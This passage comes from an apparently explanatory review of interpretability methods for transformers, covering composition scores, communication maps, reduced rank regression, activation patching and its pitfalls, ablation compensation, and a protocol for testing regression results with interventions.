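where $W_l$ is the $l$-th rank-one component and $q_l$ is its share of $\|W\|_F^2$. This holds because the components' input directions are perpendicular, so the squared sizes of the matrices $RW_l$ add up.

Averaging can hide a narrow channel almost completely. Suppose the reader and writer each have 64 equally strong directions in a 768-dimensional stream. One write direction coincides with one read direction, and the rest have random orientations. The matching component has $C^2 = 1/64$, twelve times the chance level of $1/768$, but the whole-matrix $C^2$ is only 16 percent above chance.

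Key composition was the exception. Merullo and colleagues found that no component stood out in the connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token. Head 5.5 is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

### Whole matrices compared with chance

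Wang nevertheless used whole-matrix scores in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. These scores ranked head 4.11 as the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head that Wang had identified in GPT-2 small. The map covers seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, and scores every head, neuron and embedding matrix against every component that could read from it. Scoring took 15 seconds for the smallest model and 11 minutes for the largest on one consumer GPU.

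Each score has an exact chance level. If one of the two matrices is rotated at random, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$, whatever the singular values. Wang also gives the exact variance, which a participation ratio like the one introduced earlier makes easier to interpret. Let $P_R$ be the participation ratio of the reader's squared singular values, and $P_W$ the writer's. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\frac{1}{P_R} - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{P_W} - \frac1d\Big).$$

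In the example of two heads with one matching direction, both ratios are 64, and the standard deviation of $C^2$ is 0.000026. A score only 16 percent above chance is therefore 7.8 standard deviations above it.

Averaged over the three types of composition, between 70 and 89 percent of each model's head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Many were below chance, which means one head writes mostly where the other doesn't read.

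| Composition | GPT-2 small: above chance | GPT-2 small: below chance | Pythia-6.9B: above chance | Pythia-6.9B: below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were this far above or below chance. In Pythia-160m, most key and query pairs were above chance within the first thousand training steps, while most of the avoidance developed later.

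Results far from chance are thus too common to identify a connection. In GPT-2 small, the median for query pairs above the cutoff is 18 standard deviations, so the hypothetical pair at 7.8 would be unremarkable. Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same type, separated by the same number of layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections. A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five groups, one of which contained all five induction heads.

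To test that group, Wang gave the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Replacing the outputs of the group's 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7 percent of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random groups matched by layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 percent, so the map had grouped them with other heads that help with copying.

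The difference from Merullo and colleagues' result probably comes partly from how much information each circuit has to transmit. An inhibition head can work by transmitting one number that indicates the first or second name. A previous-token head has to transmit which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and that may take many dimensions. If all 64 of its components had twice the chance value of $C^2$, the whole-matrix $C^2$ would also be twice chance, or 49 standard deviations above it under the same assumptions, but no component would stand out. This would explain both results on key composition, although neither Merullo and colleagues nor Wang tested the explanation.

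Wang's validation was also easier to pass than the test that the whole-matrix scores failed. Wang tested whether a group of 30 heads mattered for copying, not whether particular inhibition heads scored higher with a particular mover head. Other evidence suggests that the composition score is weak at identifying such specific connections. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared heads by the angles between their subspaces and recovered the known interactions in the name task more clearly than the composition score did. Whole-matrix scores therefore seem suited to broad channels and groups of heads, while narrow channels require a decomposition.

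### A plane that the model needs for copying

Wang also pooled the scores of all heads to look for stream directions that matter to the whole model. Each direction's total is the sum of its squared couplings with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two most strongly associated with token position relative to token identity, and removed the plane spanned by these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final output.

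The table compares this with removing the top two principal components of activations in the middle of the model. The loss columns show how much worse each model predicted ordinary text, in nats. An increase of 1.6 nats multiplies perplexity by about five.

| Model | Copying lost, plane from the map | Rise in text loss | Copying lost, top two components | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
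| GPT-2 small | 92% | 1.6 | 87% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 83% | 3.4 | 89% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 82% | 1.3 | 87% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 96% | 8.1 | 42% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% | 9.7 | 78% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 8.6 | 85% | 8.2 |

Removing a random plane destroyed at most 3 percent of copying in these models. Wang left out the seventh model, GPT-Neo, because removing random planes destroyed 60 to 98 percent of its copying.

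The two methods find different planes. In every model, at least one direction in the plane from the map was nearly perpendicular to the plane of the top components. But removing the top components also destroyed much of the copying, and in GPT-2 medium and large it destroyed slightly more than removing the map's plane did. The map's advantage in the GPT-2 models is that removing its plane does less damage beyond the loss of copying.

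The Pythia results are much weaker evidence of a plane specialized for copying. A rise of 8.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3,300, and we can't expect a model that predicts almost nothing well to predict repeated text. The Pythia models also have no position embedding matrix, so Wang had to estimate the position signal from activations. Wang also used the knowledge that copying depends on position to choose the directions. In Pythia-160m, the two directions with the highest pooled scores accounted for only 46 percent of copying.

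### Adding the activations back

The obvious way to get from the permitted channel to the used one is to combine the weights with recorded activations. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, did this for attention. The decomposition $W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ splits the score between positions $i$ and $j$ into

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

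Each term depends on the activations as well as the singular value. A direction with $\sigma_k = 10$ contributes 0.2 if the two projections are 0.1 and 0.2, while one with $\sigma_k = 2$ contributes 24 if they are 3 and 4. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used this decomposition to trace connections in GPT-2, and the paper distinguishes it from static analysis of the weight matrices.

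Franco and Crovella describe the steps in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the 2025 work. They subtract the average score of the other positions from the score of the attended one, then find the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to that difference. The residual stream is the sum of what each component writes to it, so they can divide each term among those components. Repeating this for earlier heads traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model. The subspaces spanned by the chosen directions were consistently small, and removing the signals in them affected the model's performance while leaving the residual stream vectors nearly unchanged.

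Subtracting an average is a linear substitute for softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the actual attention weight instead. Its method ranks every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction by estimated effect on that weight, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. For the name task, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the remaining signals used just one singular direction. The method also handles rotary position embeddings, which had prevented Merullo and colleagues from calculating query and key composition in some models.

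In these circuits, the signals between components vary with the prompt while the weights stay the same. In GPT-2 small, heads received different signals depending on the order of the names in the prompt. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A regression on pooled text would combine these signals into one subspace, and a composition score would be the same for every prompt.

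Their method has a narrower purpose than reduced rank regression, though, because it explains why a head attends to a position but not what information the head moves from there. Each result also applies to only one prompt, so finding the directions that matter across a corpus requires combining many circuits.

### Strong alignment in networks that only memorized

Results from a small network give reason for caution when inferring function from alignment. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 97. Such networks memorize their training examples early but may generalize to new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. Mehendale and Chopra compared the 11 strongest directions that attention writes with the 11 strongest that the MLP layer reads.

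In 14 networks that had generalized, the average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for random subspaces. In seven networks that had memorized the training examples but scored at most 13 percent on new ones, the averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the training settings.

The alignment in the memorizing networks is probably real. The network predicts the answer at the position of the equals sign, where the token is always the same, so attention supplies all the information about the two numbers. The MLP layer needs that information whether the network has memorized the answers or learned to add. High alignment is therefore reasonable evidence of a channel in this network, but it does not show what the network does with the information or whether it has found a general solution.

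### What the weights leave out

A composition score between two heads does not depend on where the second head attends, so it can be high even if that head never attends to positions where the first writes anything informative. Scores between neurons have a similar problem because neurons respond nonlinearly. For two neurons, the composition score is the absolute cosine between one's write vector and the other's read vector. Wang found 2,066 pairs in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.5, where chance would produce essentially none. On natural text, the median absolute correlation between the activations of such pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. These channels seem to be in use, but a correlation of 0.31 corresponds to only about 10 percent of the variance, and some of that may come from shared inputs.

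Normalization complicates the analysis of a single connection less than that of a chain of components. At a given position, it scales every write into a reader by the same input-dependent factor, so it does not change how the writers rank. Along a chain, each step has its own factor, which adds to the uncertainty about the strength of the whole path.

Omitting indirect paths is more serious. GPT-2 small has ten layers between its first and last, each with 12 heads. A path from a head in the first layer to one in the last can pass through one head in each of these layers or skip the layer, so there are $13^{10}$ paths, about 138 billion, even without the MLP layers, and only one is direct. One could multiply the matrices along an indirect path, but the path's effect would also depend on the attention weights and normalization factors at every step.

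### What regression adds

The direct path doesn't require a regression, even when usage matters. A researcher can record A's writes, estimate their covariance $\Sigma_a$, and calculate the eigenvalues of $R\Sigma_a R^\top$, which are the communicated variances of the direct contribution. This calculation uses the known $R$, so writes from other components can't bias it. Suppose A writes $a = z + e$, where the shared signal $z$ has variance 1 and $e$ has variance 0.25, while another component writes $-z$ along the same direction. If B reads the direction with gain 1, the direct contribution has variance 1.25. Regressing B's whole read on A's write instead gives a slope of 0.2 and a communicated variance of 0.05.

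Regression is more useful when no single known matrix describes the connection. It summarizes all paths from A to B, weights them by how much the model uses them on real text, and can predict activations that come after a nonlinearity. But it mixes A's influence on B with the effects of inputs that A and B share.

The weights can help separate the two. As shown earlier, the fitted map from A's write to B's read is $R$ plus one term for each other component. A researcher who knows $R$ can calculate each term separately. Dividing every write by B's recorded normalization factor keeps the sum exact.

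A cannot affect components that come before it or run in parallel with it, so their terms are entirely due to shared inputs, and a researcher can subtract them. In the example, the slope of 0.2 is the sum of 1 from the direct connection and $-0.8$ from the other component. If that component comes before A, the $-0.8$ is entirely bias. If it comes after A, it may instead be responding to A's write by cancelling part of it, and a researcher may not be able to distinguish this from a shared input using recordings alone.

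## Testing by intervention which directions drive the target

To test whether a direction $v$ in component A drives component B, a researcher runs the model twice on the same text, adds $\varepsilon v$ to A's activation $a$ in the second run, and looks for a change in B's activation $b$. The shift can't affect earlier layers, earlier token positions or components that run in parallel with A, so these stay fixed without statistical control. A difference in $b$ therefore can't come from inputs that A and B share.

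### Direct and total effects

The difference between the two runs is the total effect of the shift along every path from A to B. Suppose a component M between A and B adds $-0.9$ times A's write to the stream, and B reads that direction with gain 1. Shifting A's write by 1 then changes B's read by only 0.1. Holding M's write at its original value gives the direct effect, which is 1.

For small shifts, let $D$ contain the direct effects of A on B, $P$ the total effects of A on the components in between, and $Q$ the direct effects of those components on B. The total effect is then

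$$J = D + QP .$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the model again, holding the writes of all intermediate components at their recorded values so that only B responds. This is a form of path patching. The researcher also has to decide whether to let B's attention weights and normalization factor change. If B is an attention head, freezing its attention weights limits the test to its value path.

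The direct and total effects are equal if no component lies between A and B, as with an attention head and the MLP layer of the same block in GPT-2. Otherwise, the direct effect is the one to compare with B's input weights. A regression without controls for intermediate components should agree with the total effect if it identifies the driving directions correctly.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

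Suppose A has three uncorrelated coordinates and the target is

$$b = (a_1,\ z,\ 3a_3).$$

Here $z$ is a signal with variance 4 that B reads from the stream without using A. A's second coordinate is a noisy copy of $z$, $a_2 = z + e$, where $e$ has variance 0.01. The variances of $a_1$ and $a_3$ are 1 and 0.01.

Each source coordinate covaries with only one target coordinate, so its communicated variance is their squared covariance divided by the source variance. This gives $4^2/4.01 = 3.99$ for $a_2$, 1 for $a_1$ and 0.09 for $a_3$. Shifting each coordinate by 1 changes the target by 3 for $a_3$, by 1 for $a_1$ and not at all for $a_2$, which is the opposite order.

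The two reversals have different causes. Reduced rank regression puts $a_2$ first because $z$ links it to the target, although B never uses $a_2$. It puts $a_3$ last because $a_3$ varies little. Ranking the coordinates by their fitted weights would correct the position of $a_3$, whose weight is 3. But the weight for $a_2$ would be 0.998, almost the same as the weight for $a_1$.

Whether $a_3$ should rank first also depends on the kind of intervention. Ablation removes the activity along a direction, usually by replacing it with zero or its average. Patching replaces it with the value from another text. In both cases, the size of the shift depends on how much the source normally varies, whereas a researcher who adds a fixed or random perturbation chooses its size.

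| Source coordinate | Communicated variance | Mean squared change: average ablation | Mean squared change: patching from a random text | Squared change: shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 9 |

If the target is linear and the source coordinates are uncorrelated, ablating a coordinate to its average gives exactly the communicated variance that the regression would find without shared inputs. This ablation measures how much B depends on A's ordinary variation, while a fixed shift measures how sensitive B is to A. The regression is therefore right to rank $a_3$ low as a measure of dependence on ordinary variation, but its high ranking of $a_2$ is wrong under every intervention.

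### Silencing a brain area

Neuroscientists can ablate an entire source by silencing a brain area. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) recorded from V1 and LM, a visual area considered the mouse counterpart of V2. They used light to activate inhibitory neurons in one area, which silenced it for 150 milliseconds, and measured the other area during that time. The silencing began at one of eight times, about 65 milliseconds apart, while the mouse viewed a striped pattern for half a second.

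Silencing V1 changed the firing of 55 percent of LM neurons in at least one window, with a median change of $-33$ percent across all neurons and windows. Silencing LM affected 47 percent of V1 neurons, but some fired more and others less, so the median change was only 4 percent. Averaging over neurons would have almost completely hidden LM's influence on V1.

For each window, Javadzadeh and Hofer found the direction of target activity that best separated silenced trials from normal ones. These directions changed quickly. Their similarity decayed with a time constant of about 120 milliseconds in most conditions, and about 15 milliseconds for LM's influence on V1 when the pattern signalled a reward. The 15-millisecond estimate is shorter than the spacing between windows, so it mainly means that little similarity remained by the next window. The average activity patterns within each area changed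 much more slowly.

A simulation in which silencing had a constant effect on each neuron tested whether noise could explain the result. The directions changed more slowly in the simulation than in the real data. The overall size of the influence did not change significantly over time, so the same amount of influence seems to reach different groups of neurons at different moments.

Silencing the source area shows that it affects the target area, which recordings alone could not do. But the experiment measures total effects, and Javadzadeh and Hofer note that some may pass through other regions, such as the thalamus. The directions they identify are also in the target area. Silencing the whole source cannot show which source directions mattered, so the experiment doesn't directly test a communication subspace of the kind Semedo found in V1. In a transformer, researchers can shift one source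 direction at a time.

### Regression on injected noise

Testing directions one at a time is slow when the source has hundreds of them. A researcher can instead add a random perturbation $\varepsilon$ to A at each sampled token, drawn independently of the text, and record the change in the target,

$$\Delta b = b(a + \varepsilon) - b(a).$$

Regressing $\Delta b$ on $\varepsilon$ gives

$$W_\varepsilon = \Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \Delta b).$$

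If the target is linear in A, then $\Delta b = J\varepsilon$ and the regression recovers $J^\top$. Shared inputs cannot bias this estimate, because the perturbation is drawn independently of them. If the target is nonlinear and the perturbation is normally distributed, Stein's lemma implies that $W_\varepsilon$ is the average derivative of the target over both texts and perturbations. A's activations don't have to be normal, since the researcher chooses the distribution of $\varepsilon$.

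Reduced rank regression of $\Delta b$ on $\varepsilon$ is therefore a valid causal estimator for perturbations of that size and distribution. In the three-coordinate example, $\Delta b = (\varepsilon_1, 0, 3\varepsilon_3)$, so $a_2$ correctly gets no weight. The method ranks $a_3$ above $a_1$ if the noise has equal variance in every direction, but reverses that order, matching the ablation result, if the noise has the same covariance as A's natural activity.

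Subtracting the unperturbed activation makes the estimated effects more precise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate and we take 10,000 samples. Without the subtraction, the natural variation of $z$ would give the estimated effects on the second target coordinate a standard error of 0.2. The subtraction cancels $z$, so those estimates are exactly zero.

Automatic differentiation can also compute the derivatives at each token, but it typically takes one backward pass per target coordinate. The regression needs only two forward passes per sample, and it can use perturbations large enough for the target's nonlinearity to matter. Opposite effects in different contexts can still cancel in $W_\varepsilon$, but not in the mean squared change, so both are worth reporting.

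### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention may give the model activations that no text would produce. Shifting $a_3$ by 1 moves it ten standard deviations, and B's response to that shift may have little to do with its normal behavior. Noise that is small in each coordinate can still be large overall. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 768 coordinates, the perturbation has a typical length of 2.8.

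Patching in values from real text can still produce an unusual activation. For example, if two source units have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.8, patching only unit 1 from an activation of $(1.5, 1.5)$ into one of $(-1.5, -1.5)$ gives $(1.5, -1.5)$. Each value is ordinary by itself, but their difference is 4.7 standard deviations from its mean.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of interventions take activations outside their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how later parts of the network respond to it. The paper illustrates both cases with the same kind of patch.

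Smaller perturbations reduce the risk but may fail to activate a neuron that ordinary differences between texts would activate. A sensible check is to repeat the test with perturbations of several sizes, up to about one natural standard deviation, and see whether the effect per unit of shift stays similar.

### Patches that work through an unused pathway

A patch can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use the patched direction to transmit the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

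Patching along a direction $v$ of length one replaces $h$ with

$$h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v ,$$

where $h'$ is the activation for another input. Let $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5. But the information normally reaches the output through unit 3, which the patch leaves at 1. The patch takes the variation of unit 1 and uses it to activate unit 2.

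A shift along the direction $v$ changes the output, so $v$ drives the output. This does not show that the network normally sends the input through $v$.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task described earlier. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent, to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They applied it both to the residual stream after MLP layer 8 and to the neurons of that layer, which lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but contributes little to the task.

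The percentages below measure how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other. At 100 percent the average preference is gone, and above 100 percent it has reversed. The connected part of a direction in the layer is the part that the layer's output matrix passes on. For a direction in the residual stream, it is the part that can affect the queries of three mover heads.

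| Location | All activity | Learned direction | Connected part only | Disconnected part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of MLP layer 8 | $-8\%$ | 46.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction had a substantial effect, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself, also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the mover heads' attention was most sensitive.

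Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in many MLP layers between two communicating components. Such a layer's output matrix can write in nearly any direction of the residual stream, and its neurons usually retain much of the information in the stream. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that natural activity often has a disconnected part, so a direction with such a part can still faithfully describe what the network represents. In the small network, they split the direction for unit 3, $(0,0,1)$, into a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a disconnected part. Patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the direction seems to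 fail the test even though Makelov and colleagues consider it correct.

This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one. The output then reaches 5 and the apparent failure disappears, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the failure worse. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also reaches 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction of the hidden layer affects the output. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can distinguish correct from misleading directions.

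Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The learned MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the prediction by itself.

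Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because it tested each direction on the same single pair of facts used to learn it. Makelov, Lange and colleagues published a conference version in 2024 with Atticus Geiger, who had also co-written the reply. They write that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset.

Least squares can give weight to a source direction that varies with the target but is disconnected from it. If the fitted direction also has a small dormant component, patching along the fitted direction may appear to confirm the regression. For an MLP layer, a researcher can reduce this risk by using the layer's output vector as the source instead of its neuron activations, because the output vector contains nothing that the output matrix discards.

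### Compensation by later components

Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. When researchers remove the main mover heads in the name task, backup heads partly replace them, and heads that normally lower the correct answer's score do so less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews such findings. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to layer normalization and part to a small number of neurons. Removing a component's output may shorten the residual stream vector, and normalization then scales up everything that remains.

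If the compensating component lies between A and B, it reduces A's total effect on B but not the direct effect. If B is a backup component, removing A may change B strongly even though B hardly responds to A's variation in ordinary text. A regression on recorded activations cannot detect this, because the recordings contain no cases in which A is missing.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two ways of removing attention heads that retrieve information from the context. Removing the heads entirely made selected backup heads contribute more to the output on average. Removing their output only from the direct input to selected later heads left the backup heads' contribution about the same or slightly lower. Heads that suppress copying contributed more when only this direct path was cut. The backup response must therefore depend on something other than the missing direct input, and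 testing the direct path alone would not have revealed it.

The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of one intervention, some of them outside the normal range. Merullo and colleagues deleted parts of single heads, while Wang replaced whole heads with their averages, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Small perturbations avoid removing a component abruptly, but their total effects still include any compensation that is active during normal operation.

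### Subspaces learned from behavior or structure

Researchers can also use interventions to choose the subspace in the first place. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, introduce the minimal viable subspace, the smallest subspace of the residual stream that is enough for a given task. At one layer, they replace the activation $h$ at every position with

$$\mu + UU^\top(h - \mu),$$

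where $\mu$ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of $U$ span the subspace. They train $U$ to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones, and repeat this at different ranks.

The task was to judge whether a short argument was valid and answer 1 or 2. Keeping only a two-dimensional subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or a one-dimensional subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, preserved an average accuracy of 96 to 99 percent, including on nonsense words and unfamiliar phrasings. It also reduced performance on factual knowledge, memory and arithmetic to chance or below. Removing these subspaces instead lowered accuracy on the arguments to about 50 percent, which is chance, and left the other tasks largely unaffected.

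The low rank is less surprising because the answer has only two values. A subspace that contained only the model's final verdict could pass both tests, and linear probes could already detect validity at about these layers. Kean and Boix-Adsera checked whether the subspace only controlled the choice between the labels 1 and 2. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the subspace ruined the model's answers to factual questions when the labels were 1 and 2, but not when the same questions used A and B. At the middle layers, removing it did not ruin the answers to factual questions labelled 1 and 2.

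Testing a subspace by keeping it and by removing it also doesn't fully rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe. In their small network, keeping only the activity along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ turns $(x,0,x)$ into $(x/2, x/2, 0)$, and the output is still $x$. Removing that activity leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is always zero, so the misleading direction passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem because all or nearly all of its directions connect to some later component.

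The target here is the model's output. A researcher could use the same procedure between two components by training $U$ to preserve B's activation instead. Comparing the result with reduced rank regression would show whether the regression's directions are enough to preserve B's activation. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose a related comparison with principal components but have not run it.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) chooses subspaces without using a target. Its method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates the residual stream and divides the new coordinates into groups. It adjusts the rotation to bring each activation close to its nearest neighbor within every group, and merges groups that share too much information. The method relies on the idea that some features exclude one another. For example, the previous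 token can't be both "the" and "under", so the model can store all possible previous tokens in one subspace, where the activations form tight clusters.

Huang and Hahn patched the subspaces one at a time in GPT-2 small, in five cases where earlier work had identified the information involved. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative (based on sparse features), at most 0.38 for principal components, and 0.21 for random subspaces. Huang and Hahn report the settings that scored best on these tests, which probably somewhat exaggerates the advantage. The sparse-feature alternative also had more concentrated raw effects than their subspaces in two of the five cases.

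They also tested two larger models on prompts containing a false statement that contradicts the model's stored knowledge, such as the claim that Max Planck won a Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 256-dimensional subspace affected the use of stored knowledge, while a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected the use of the prompt. The evidence is less direct than in GPT-2 because the detailed circuits in these larger models are unknown.

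These subspaces are much larger than a typical communication subspace, because the method started from groups of at least 32 dimensions. They could still help check a regression. If the directions that predict B all lie within one or two of these subspaces, patching them shows whether B uses the information they contain.

### A protocol for comparing regression with intervention

Lindsay suggests judging a neuroscience method by whether it leads to predictions that later experiments confirm, for example by perturbing a network along the components the method finds. For reduced rank regression between two transformer components, such a test could have five steps.

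1. Record A and B on two sets of documents. Fit the regression to one set, choose a rank that accounts for a fixed share of the communicated variance, and check the predictions on the other set.

2. Calculate which directions of A the target can read directly. If A is an attention head with output matrix $W_O$ and B's read vectors form the rows of $R$, the matrix $RW_O$ gives the gain for each direction of the head's 64 coordinates.

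3. On the held-out documents, shift A along the predictive directions, along private directions that vary in the data, and along random directions. Each random direction should have the same source variance as one of the predictive directions, so that equal shifts are equally unusual. Measure the average and mean squared change in B, for both direct and total effects.

4. Inject random noise with A's natural covariance and apply reduced rank regression to the changes in B. The leading directions estimate the driving subspace. With equal noise in every direction, a disagreement might only reflect the difference between gain and communicated variance.

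5. Compare the predictive, readable and driving subspaces by their principal angles.

Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the angles. In the three-coordinate example, the regression at rank 2 finds $a_1$ and $a_2$, while $a_1$ and $a_3$ drive the target. The cosines are 1 and 0, so the subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. For two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional source, the average squared cosine is 0.08. The angles do not depend on how strong each direction is, so the measured effects from step 3 are still needed.

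The strictest test is whether the regression predicts the size of each change. For a small shift $\varepsilon v$, the fitted weights $W$ predict an average change of $\varepsilon W^\top v$ in B. In the example, shifting $a_2$ does not change B at all, although the regression predicts a change almost equal to the shift.

| Result | What it means for the regression |
|---|---|
| Predictive shifts change B by about the predicted amounts, and far more than private or random shifts do | Supports the claim that the predictive directions drive B |
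| Predictive shifts have no more effect than random ones | Refutes the claim and points to shared inputs |
| Private shifts affect B as much as predictive ones | Refutes the claim that the private directions don't matter to B, possibly because their effects cancel between contexts |
| The total effect matches the prediction, but the direct effect is close to zero | Supports an influence of A on B, but not a direct connection |

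Transformers also provide a negative control. Two attention heads in the same layer cannot affect each other at the same token position, so any prediction of one from the other there must come from shared inputs. If A predicts another head in its layer as well as it predicts B, then predicting B well is not evidence that A drives B. For a positive control, the researcher can set the target to $Ra$, A's direct contribution to B's read, because the correct answer is known.

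A regression may well pass for some directions and fail for others, so the results should list each direction separately. The researcher should choose the component pairs, shift sizes and criteria before running the tests. Lindsay recommends reporting every planned test, whatever the outcome, because otherwise the published cases could make a method look more reliable than it is.
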